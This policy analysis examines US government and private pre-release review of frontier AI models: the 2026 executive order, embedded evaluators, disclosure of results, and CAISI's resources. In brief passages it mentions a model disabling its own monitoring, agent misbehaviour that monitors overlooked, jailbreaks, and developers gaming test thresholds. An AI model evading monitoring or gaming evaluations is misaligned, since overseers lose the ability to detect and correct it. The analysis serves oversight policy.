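Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Most other accounts of his reasons come from unnamed sources. In *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), a senior White House official said that Sacks had seemed happy with the draft until the night before. Sacks called Trump on the morning of the ceremony without telling White House staff.

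He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the last hours. Musk has denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. The delay may also have had a practical cause, since four people told Politico that several chief executives couldn't attend at such short notice.

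The industry was divided. OpenAI had supported the outline of the order, and executives at several of the largest companies told officials afterwards that they couldn't put the order off forever, according to unnamed people in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The same people said Trump approved the order on 1 June because he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day window. He signed it the next day.

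A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the cut in the window from 90 days to 30 while others were pushing for mandatory review (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the change a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. He also said the order was meant only for models with a big jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos, not routine updates.

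### What a delay costs

A week after the signing, Sacks warned against an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes his estimate that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". If he is right, a 90-day delay would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day delay would use up a ninth to a sixth.

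A developer can keep training its next model while a review delays the release of the current one. If a company launches a model every three months and each launch slips by 90 days, customers get each one 90 days late. The delay grows from one model to the next only if the loss of revenue or user feedback also slows development. Even a constant delay matters, and a company that skips the review reaches customers first.

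Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review window would leave officials with six models under review at any time, and a 30-day window would leave them with two. Sacks's reading of the order would reduce both numbers, because most of those models would probably not count as a big jump.

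Delaying a release also hurts defenders, who can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems until they get access. The order gives trusted partners early access for this reason, but a small hospital that isn't chosen must wait with the public. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) concede that organisations outside the chosen group may be less prepared for new attacks. They still supported the order because they thought the threat was serious enough to justify the drawbacks.

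### Whether voluntary review becomes licensing

Sacks's fear that voluntary review would become compulsory looks better founded now than it did in May. Within weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By November there was a bill in Congress to make review mandatory.

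However, Lutnick relied on export-control law, which he could have used even if Trump had never signed the order, so stopping the order in May would not have protected Anthropic in June. Sacks himself defended the export controls when they came.

On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise its response to the next AI cyber threat. Something like this happened 17 days later, when Lutnick issued his order. Opponents of review can fairly say that officials overreacted to a minor bypass, but that is an argument for limiting the government's other powers as well, because a developer that avoids review but remains exposed to an export order still doesn't control its own releases.

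### Large firms, disfavoured firms and the gatekeeper

A government body that can hold back a model may end up serving the largest companies, a problem called regulatory capture, because they have the staff to help write its rules and the most to gain from slowing smaller rivals. Officials might also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a classified benchmark and a say in choosing trusted partners would let officials "pick winners and losers".

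Some evidence supports both worries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited a draft of the August framework that smaller companies couldn't read. One unnamed person told Politico that industry officials had also pushed for the intelligence community to lead the reviews. Under the signed order, the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. The companies were lobbying over who would examine them, though they may have done so because they trusted the NSA to keep secrets. As for punishment, Lutnick's June order applied to a company already fighting the administration in court.

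But in May, even without a formal gatekeeper, a few executives who could telephone the president helped to stop an order that other companies wanted. A start-up has no such access, and would probably do better under a published rule than under a system of private calls.

### Publication and prior restraint

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House's science and technology office wrote that it was narrow because overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

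American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Software can count as speech too. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export-licence rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

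A developer that publishes a model's weights could compare itself to Bernstein, the mathematician who wanted to publish his code. The comparison is harder to make for Fable 5, because Anthropic never publishes the model's weights. Anthropic could argue instead that the model's answers are speech, but the law on this is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

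Even a strong free-speech claim might not rule out review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. If courts applied the same test to AI models, officials could still review them under those conditions. Anthropic's draft bill, which would make the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, comes much closer to meeting the test than Lutnick's letter did.

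### What holding back one model achieves

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and no American review can stop a Chinese company from publishing one. Critics can therefore argue that delaying a closed model achieves little if attackers can soon download an equally capable open one.

The lag on cyber tests had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by July, according to UK AISI's measurements. Sacks's estimate of 6 to 9 months is for China as a whole, and Fox Business doesn't report how he reached it.

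Suppose a closed model is ready for release on 1 January and an open-weight model will match it on 1 May. If trusted partners get the closed model in January and the public gets it in February, the partners have a month to find and repair flaws before attackers can misuse it. The open-weight model arrives too late to affect that head start. But if officials hold back the closed model until July, attackers can use the open-weight one from May, and most defenders spend two months without a better-guarded alternative.

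The gap between open and closed models therefore limits how long a delay can be useful, but a short delay can still help. How much a one-month delay helps depends on what needs repairing. A bank that can update its software in two weeks gains a lot, while a water utility that needs two years to replace old equipment gains very little.

The argument will become stronger if the gap between closed and open-weight models keeps shrinking. With a gap of one month, an open-weight model could arrive just as the 30 days of government access ended, before partners had received the closed one. This is a good argument against holding back a model indefinitely, as the June order might have done. But it applies equally to a developer that delays its own model for safety, so it doesn't show that private evaluators would be better than officials at deciding when to delay a release.

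### Private evaluators and what they can publish

Private testing before release is already routine. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. One of the main testers is METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and how they might escape control. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a version without guardrails and access to the model's raw chain of thought. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

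METR takes no payment for these assessments, though developers supply access and computing tokens. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its work on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and its work on DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. Like CAISI, private testers need a developer's permission only to test closed models.

Companies have since begun to let some evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed it in September, saying evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this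 did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

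OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what they learn from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

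Embedded evaluators could catch problems that a review shortly before launch would miss, such as the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures the company's own monitors may have overlooked.

The companies still choose their evaluators, and some of those evaluators have other reasons to please them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators had published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they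 assess.

Financial auditing shows the risk of having companies pay their own evaluators. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen had approved its accounts.

### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September made outside evaluation an industry-wide promise. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, which begins with the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether these controls work.

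The accord is the closest thing to an official endorsement of leaving the decision with developers. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, as Business Standard noted, and the companies will meet to set their own standards. Zuckerberg, who had spoken to Trump before Trump dropped the May order, called the accord "a significant positive step". But it doesn't define an audit result that should stop a launch, so two companies with equally bad audits could make opposite decisions and both keep their promise.

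The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, so they have not ruled out the shift from voluntary to mandatory that Sacks warned Trump about.

### If the developer ends the access

Suppose an embedded team finds, two weeks before launch, that a model can disable its own monitoring. The developer could fix the problem, but it could also launch anyway, redact the evidence or decline to renew its agreement with the team. METR could publicly object to a redaction by Anthropic, and customers might notice. But METR couldn't stop the launch, or test the next model if Anthropic had withdrawn its access.

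UK AISI has the same weakness, as Anthropic's reported refusal over Mythos 5.1 shows, so the objection applies to any review that needs the developer's permission. A private evaluator has an added problem if developers pay it, because it may soften a report to win the next contract. METR avoids that pressure by refusing payment, but it still needs developers to give it access.

The law on company accounts suggests a partial remedy. American companies listed on a stock exchange choose and pay their auditors, but they must have one, and they must disclose a change of auditor within four business days. Congress could apply the same rules to AI developers and their evaluators and still leave release decisions to the developers. A developer that dismissed its evaluator would then have to disclose the dismissal publicly and find another evaluator.

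That would make it harder to escape scrutiny, but a developer could still ignore what the evaluator found. Amodei, who heads the company that has gone furthest with embedded evaluators, does not think they are enough by themselves and wants the government to be able to block the model in that case. According to The Decoder, he would also make testing by qualified third parties mandatory for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

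## How much can be published without weakening the tests

Defenders of the White House's confidential framework fear that publishing more about reviews would help attackers and let developers train models to pass the tests. Critics want to read the rules and the reasons for decisions. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because officials could publish some parts of a review and keep others secret.

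| What officials could disclose | Who would gain most | What harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure: who tests, for how long, and who decides | Small developers, customers, Congress | Little, apart from details of how the government protects the models it holds |
| The threshold: what capability or score leads to a review or restriction | Developers planning a launch | Developers may stop just below it; a very precise one could reveal weak points in national defences |
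| The test items: the actual tasks and questions | Scientists who want to check them for errors | Developers can train on them; some contain dangerous knowledge |
| The results | Customers and defenders | Details of a jailbreak help attackers; early results can give away trade secrets |
| The reasons for an intervention | The developer, its customers, the courts | They may expose an unrepaired flaw or an intelligence source |

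### Training to the test

Suppose officials restrict any model that can exploit at least 60 of 100 software flaws, and publish both the cut-off and the list. The 100 are a fair sample of 1,000 flaws that attackers could use. A new model can exploit 70 of the 100 and 700 of the 1,000. Its developer trains it to fail on 11 of the listed flaws, so it scores 59 and avoids the restriction. Its score has fallen by 16%, but it can still exploit 689 of the 1,000 flaws, so the danger has fallen by less than 2%.

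If officials publish the cut-off but secretly draw the 100 flaws at random, the developer doesn't know which flaws to train on. To score 59 on average, it has to bring the total down from 700 to 590, and the model still has a 46% chance of scoring 60 or more by chance. To cut that chance to about 2%, the developer would have to bring the total down to about 500, so even a developer that knows the exact cut-off has to make the model much less dangerous.

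This is the best reply to the claim that a public threshold would ruin the tests. But a model that can exploit 590 flaws is hardly safer than one that can exploit 610, and developers would still aim for just below the threshold. Officials could reduce that incentive by retesting any model near the threshold, or by setting lighter conditions for it.

Safeguard tests have the same weakness. If testers publish their attack prompts, a developer can train its filter to block them, but the filter may still miss slightly different prompts.

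Car makers have done something similar. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit funded by insurers, began testing cars by crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there. The institute then began rating both sides.

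Training to the test is easier with AI models, which can memorise answers. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* calls the benchmarks used to compare models "essentially take-home tests" that are fairly easy to cheat on. Its example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz also thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall in a British and American government study of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. However, a model can be good at ordinary coding and poor at hacking without having been trained for a test.

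### Whether a threshold can stay secret

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as covered. A company that asks often enough could work out roughly where the classified threshold lies. Suppose it grades its own models from 0 to 100 for hacking ability, and the threshold corresponds to some point on that scale. If it asks about a model graded 50 and officials say it isn't covered, the threshold must be above 50. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so five answers would narrow it to about three points.

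Real answers would be less informative, because the company's test would only roughly match the government's. But a large developer with many models would still learn a lot about the threshold over a few years, while a start-up asking about its first model would learn almost nothing. So a secret threshold would be hardest to work out for the companies with the least experience of review.

A better argument for keeping some of the threshold classified is that a hostile government could infer which American systems were weak if the threshold described exactly which systems a model had to break into. Officials could avoid this by publishing a general description and classifying the details. OpenAI has done roughly that with its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, which describes the kind of attack and the amount of human help but names no target.

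### Procedures for secret decisions

The US government already publishes a procedure for some of its secret decisions about software. When an American agency discovers a flaw in a widely used program, it may want to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. A group of agencies decides whether to tell the program's maker, and the NSA handles the group's administration. In 2017 the White House published the group's charter, which lists the agencies involved, what they must weigh and how quickly they must respond. Decisions about particular flaws can remain classified.

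Officials could publish the steps of the AI framework in the same way and leave out how they protect the models they hold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion piece from August, argues that people should not worry much about the secrecy, because the science is too young for officials to have much to hide. It says the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

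That is a good reason to keep offensive findings secret, but not to withhold the list of steps. The piece also compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades to become safe. Flying became safer partly because investigators published what had caused crashes, so that other manufacturers and airlines could learn from them.

### What the British and American testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its test items secret but describes the types of test it runs and publishes results for named models. No attack is publicly known to have resulted from these reports. That is only modest reassurance, since attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas. Still, nobody can learn how to carry out an attack from a score of 3 out of 10.

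Publication may also reduce a testing body's access to models if it depends on developers' cooperation, because a company that expects an embarrassing report could stop handing them over. Any voluntary scheme runs this risk, though no public evidence suggests that it is why Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers.

CAISI has also published detailed results, mostly about Chinese models. In September 2025 NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI evaluated an earlier Kimi model that November, and in May 2026 CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. Its main public reports on named American models are still those on the joint tests with the British from late 2024.

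Developers can publish a tester's findings themselves. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, or its findings may have stayed private.

### The halt in June 2026

Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its assessments, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The same people said CAISI was still testing models internally.

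The halt was partial. CAISI finished its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Both concern Chinese models. In November AP reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the Kimi K3 report does appear to be its latest public assessment. Officials may have banned only reports on American models at first, but it is hard to tell because CAISI had published few of those before June.

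Officials can disclose one model's results and obscure another's, as they did in the Kimi K3 report. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. The report doesn't name the American models, so a bank can learn from it that some are very good at hacking, but not which ones. Withholding the names can't do much to stop attackers from finding out, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own models' scores on hacking tests.

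Members of both parties asked about the halt:

- Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones.
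- Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick on 13 August for the specific justification for blocking the reports. He wanted an answer by 1 September.
- Two Democratic senators wrote about the wider secrecy in October. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that they asked how far industry had influenced the unpublished framework.

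No public answer to Budd or Khanna is known. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 report 12 days after Budd's letter and made it public, but may have planned to do so anyway. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but he is not reported to have explained the halt. In November the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre.

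The only known explanation for the halt is that agencies were implementing the executive order. But they had finished the framework by August, so that explanation was much weaker by November.

Khanna also objected that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had required CAISI to study both and, where appropriate, publish the results. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Attackers can't use results like these, so security is a poor reason to withhold them. But CAISI may not have run the tests this time, since the Kimi K3 study was a preliminary one on cyber capabilities.

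### Publishing after a repair

For decades, security researchers have had to balance warning the public against helping attackers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and publishes the details once a fix is available. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If the maker misses it, the team normally publishes anyway, because makers tend to leave flaws unfixed when they are under no pressure.

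In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without any technical details. A government tester could similarly announce that it had found two universal jailbreaks in a model's biological safeguards and had told the developer on 3 March. Customers would know that the safeguards needed work, and Congress could see how long the repair took. Attackers would learn only that a jailbreak existed, which they could have assumed, since Anthropic itself thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant to them.

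The software timetable would need some changes for AI:

- A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can protect every user at once, so there is less reason to wait 30 days after a repair.
- Some jailbreaks exploit a general weakness that the developer can't fully repair. If testers published the method when a deadline passed, they would give attackers a working technique. They should publish the severity and withhold the method for as long as it still works.
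- Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 findings four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights, which was nearly the last moment when a warning could have changed its plans.

When the flaw is in another company's product, such as a water utility's control system, the testers should keep the method secret until customers have installed a repair, but they can publish the model's overall hacking score sooner.

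### Letting outsiders check what stays secret

When test items are secret, outsiders can't find any mistakes in them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate outside assessors from government-funded defence research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model counts as covered. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision.

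This would allow an expert to challenge a bad test without making the test public. The assessors would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors also reported to Congress and published how often they disagreed with the NSA.

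The federation accepts that adding an assessor takes time and resources. The assessors could save some of that time by checking the benchmark before any developer submits a model. They would then need to look only at disputed cases during the 30 days of government access.

The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Publishing these criteria would carry little risk. For example, a rule that water utilities above a certain size may apply would help utilities decide whether applying is worth the effort, without giving attackers anything useful. The names of the organisations chosen are more sensitive, because a thief could use them to work out where to look for access to a powerful model.

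Unclassified summaries would help the public most, though officials could choose to summarise only the reassuring parts. In August, the five Democratic senators requested something similar, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Officials would have less room to be selective if they had to fill in the same form for every model. The form could give the version tested, the length of the test, the areas covered, the number of serious flaws found and repaired, and any disagreement from the outside assessors. Officials could wait until the day of release to publish it, to protect trade secrets.

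The evidence supports keeping test items secret while they are in use. After that, officials could publish the ones that contain no dangerous knowledge. The evidence also supports withholding the technical details of any flaw or jailbreak that still works, whether they appear in the results or in the reasons for an intervention. Intelligence sources need the same protection. Officials have much less reason to withhold the procedure, a general description of the threshold, the overall scores of a released model, or a short explanation of why they restricted it. After the order against Fable 5, officials anonymously gave reporters several reasons for it, and Anthropic publicly described the bypass. A written explanation without the sensitive details would probably have revealed little more to attackers, and it would have told Anthropic and its customers which reason the order was based on.

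## Whether the reviewers have the skill, money and independence they need

Publishing more about reviews helps only if the reviewers can find serious flaws and are free to report them. The British institute has far more money than the US centre and still publishes results on named American models. The US centre has had three leaders since April 2026, and its senior staff now reportedly answer to the White House.

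### Money, staff and computing power

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Over roughly that period, the number of American developers with testing agreements grew from two to five. The UK's AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at May 2026 exchange rates.

| | US centre | UK AISI |
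|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Staff | A "tiny" division, in AP's description | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Computing power | Anthropic has promised to set some aside for government testing | Priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion |
| Classified knowledge | Can test in classified settings and call on experts from other agencies | Recruits from the intelligence agencies and works with them |

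UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. At that salary, the whole budget of its US counterpart would pay for 51 people and leave nothing for computing or secure rooms. UK AISI could pay 100 people that much with less than a quarter of its budget.

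The gap is likely to grow. On 24 October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, that would raise its annual budget by almost half. In Washington, H.R. 9363, the bill that would write CAISI into law, provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

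The US government as a whole can spend more on testing than these figures show, because the NSA and the national laboratories have their own experts and budgets. But the NSA is much less likely to publish what it finds, so its budget doesn't replace a civilian centre's.

Both bodies have shown they can find flaws. CAISI's small team discovered how to take over the computers that ChatGPT Agent was using. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star, and in spring 2026 it needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. CAISI is probably limited by the number of models it can test thoroughly, rather than by its staff's ability.

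Testing agents takes more work than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. If a tester asks an agent to book a flight and checks only that the booking exists, she will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. Someone has to examine every step, so a centre with a few dozen staff can test far fewer tasks than if it checked only the results.

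### Changes of leadership at the US centre

The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. She had been in the job for a year. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times.

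His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director while also running NIST, the centre's parent agency. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

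Testers can keep working under an acting director, but one who also runs the parent agency has little time to defend the centre's budget or argue with the White House about whether to publish a report.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

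CNA had relayed a similar report from The Information on 12 October. According to that report, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, White House involvement began around April, before the export controls on Anthropic and before officials stopped the centre's public assessments.

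Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The removal of a director within days and the halt to public assessments make this fear reasonable, although there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official also told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where officials make decisions on AI. The Fable 5 dispute supports this argument, since Lutnick may have signed his order without CAISI's view of the bypass, and its testers would have been harder to overlook if they had worked near the officials making the decision.

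The two readings can both be true, because testers can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to disagree publicly with those decisions. If the White House mainly wanted a stronger centre, it would presumably seek a bigger budget, appoint a permanent director and let the public assessments resume. Kratsios supported more resources in July, but in November AP still put the budget at $10 million and found no permanent director and no published research. The evidence so far fits the critics' reading better, though the reorganisation is too recent to judge.

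CAISSI was never independent of the president, who appoints the commerce secretary, although AP calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The change shortens the existing chain of command to the White House.

UK AISI is also close to the prime minister. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer while also serving as the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). UK AISI still published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra that month, probably in part because British ministers don't decide which models companies may release. A bad result can therefore embarrass a developer without contradicting a minister, whereas a report from CAISSI might contradict the secretary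 it works for.

It was unclear in early December whether the three officials had moved. When AP asked about the centre, the White House pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects that include standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. The group may recommend a clearer role for CAISSI, but for now it is another group with a say in the matter.

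### Who does what in Washington

At least four parts of the US government have a role in reviewing models. CAISI tests them for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, the NSA decides which models count as covered, Cairncross's office deals with developers on the framework, and the commerce secretary can impose export controls.

It makes sense to involve both CAISI and the NSA, because the NSA knows how hostile states break into networks, and CAISI, the civilian centre, has worked with developers since 2024 and can share findings with other researchers. But nobody seems to have divided the work between them clearly. According to the Wall Street Journal story, some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the executive order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. A national-security memo the White House published in June mentioned security officials in its section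 on AI threats but left out CAISI. Meanwhile, OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

Suppose CAISSI finds that Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier calendar, gives dangerous help with biological viruses, while the NSA finds its hacking ability below the threshold. Larch then isn't a covered model, so the order sets out no next step. The two bodies could also both test Larch's hacking ability and disagree. The developer might then launch, relying on one body's reassuring result, and face a restriction because of the other's.

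The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order for letting the NSA director both help set the threshold and decide which models meet it. Many agencies, including the road-safety agency, write a standard and also apply it. But carmakers can read the road-safety agency's standards and challenge them in court, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified.

If the threshold on some scale of hacking ability were 60, a director who trusted the developer of a model scoring 62 could decide that 60 was too strict and raise the threshold to 65, and a director who distrusted the developer of a model scoring 58 could lower it to 55. Each developer would learn only whether its model was covered. The director has to consult other officials, who might object, but they all work for the same president.

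The federation wants outside assessors from federally funded research centres to check the standard. It took the idea from FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies approve them. A cheaper option would be to let CAISSI set the threshold and the NSA apply it. But the NSA director must already consult Cairncross about which models are covered. If CAISSI's leaders also report to Cairncross, splitting the work this way would be a much weaker check than it appears.

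### Depending on developers for access

Voluntary access may make testers hesitate to publish embarrassing results and can make comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose two models have equally weak safeguards, but only one developer lets testers in. The testers find three universal jailbreaks, and officials delay that model's launch. The other model goes on sale with no known flaws, so the first developer is worse off for having cooperated.

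Access also varies in depth. The Star reported that UK AISI's researchers aren't told how developers train leading models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be right if developers explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret. Testers who don't know what a model was trained on can't easily tell whether it has already seen the answers to a test, which makes their results less reliable.

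Voluntary access can still be very good. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing in April, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But developers may become less open with testers whose findings could soon lead to binding rules. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

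The proposed remedy is a legal right of access. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA that right, along with information about a model's training. H.R. 9363 would not create one, because it keeps CAISI's agreements voluntary. A legal right would work best as a minimum, since no law can easily make a company's engineers as helpful as OpenAI's were when they travelled to Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

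### Depending on the government of the day

New leaders can change what a centre tests, which results it publishes and how it treats particular companies. Staff who have seen a director lose his job within days may also soften a finding before anyone asks them to. As a result, two similar models reviewed a few months apart under different directors could get different treatment.

The staff have had little job protection. On the first day of Trump's second term, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly new and easy to fire. Nearly everyone at the US AI Safety Institute was on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The dismissals didn't happen, and the personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering any. But a memo written for other reasons could easily have closed the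 institute.

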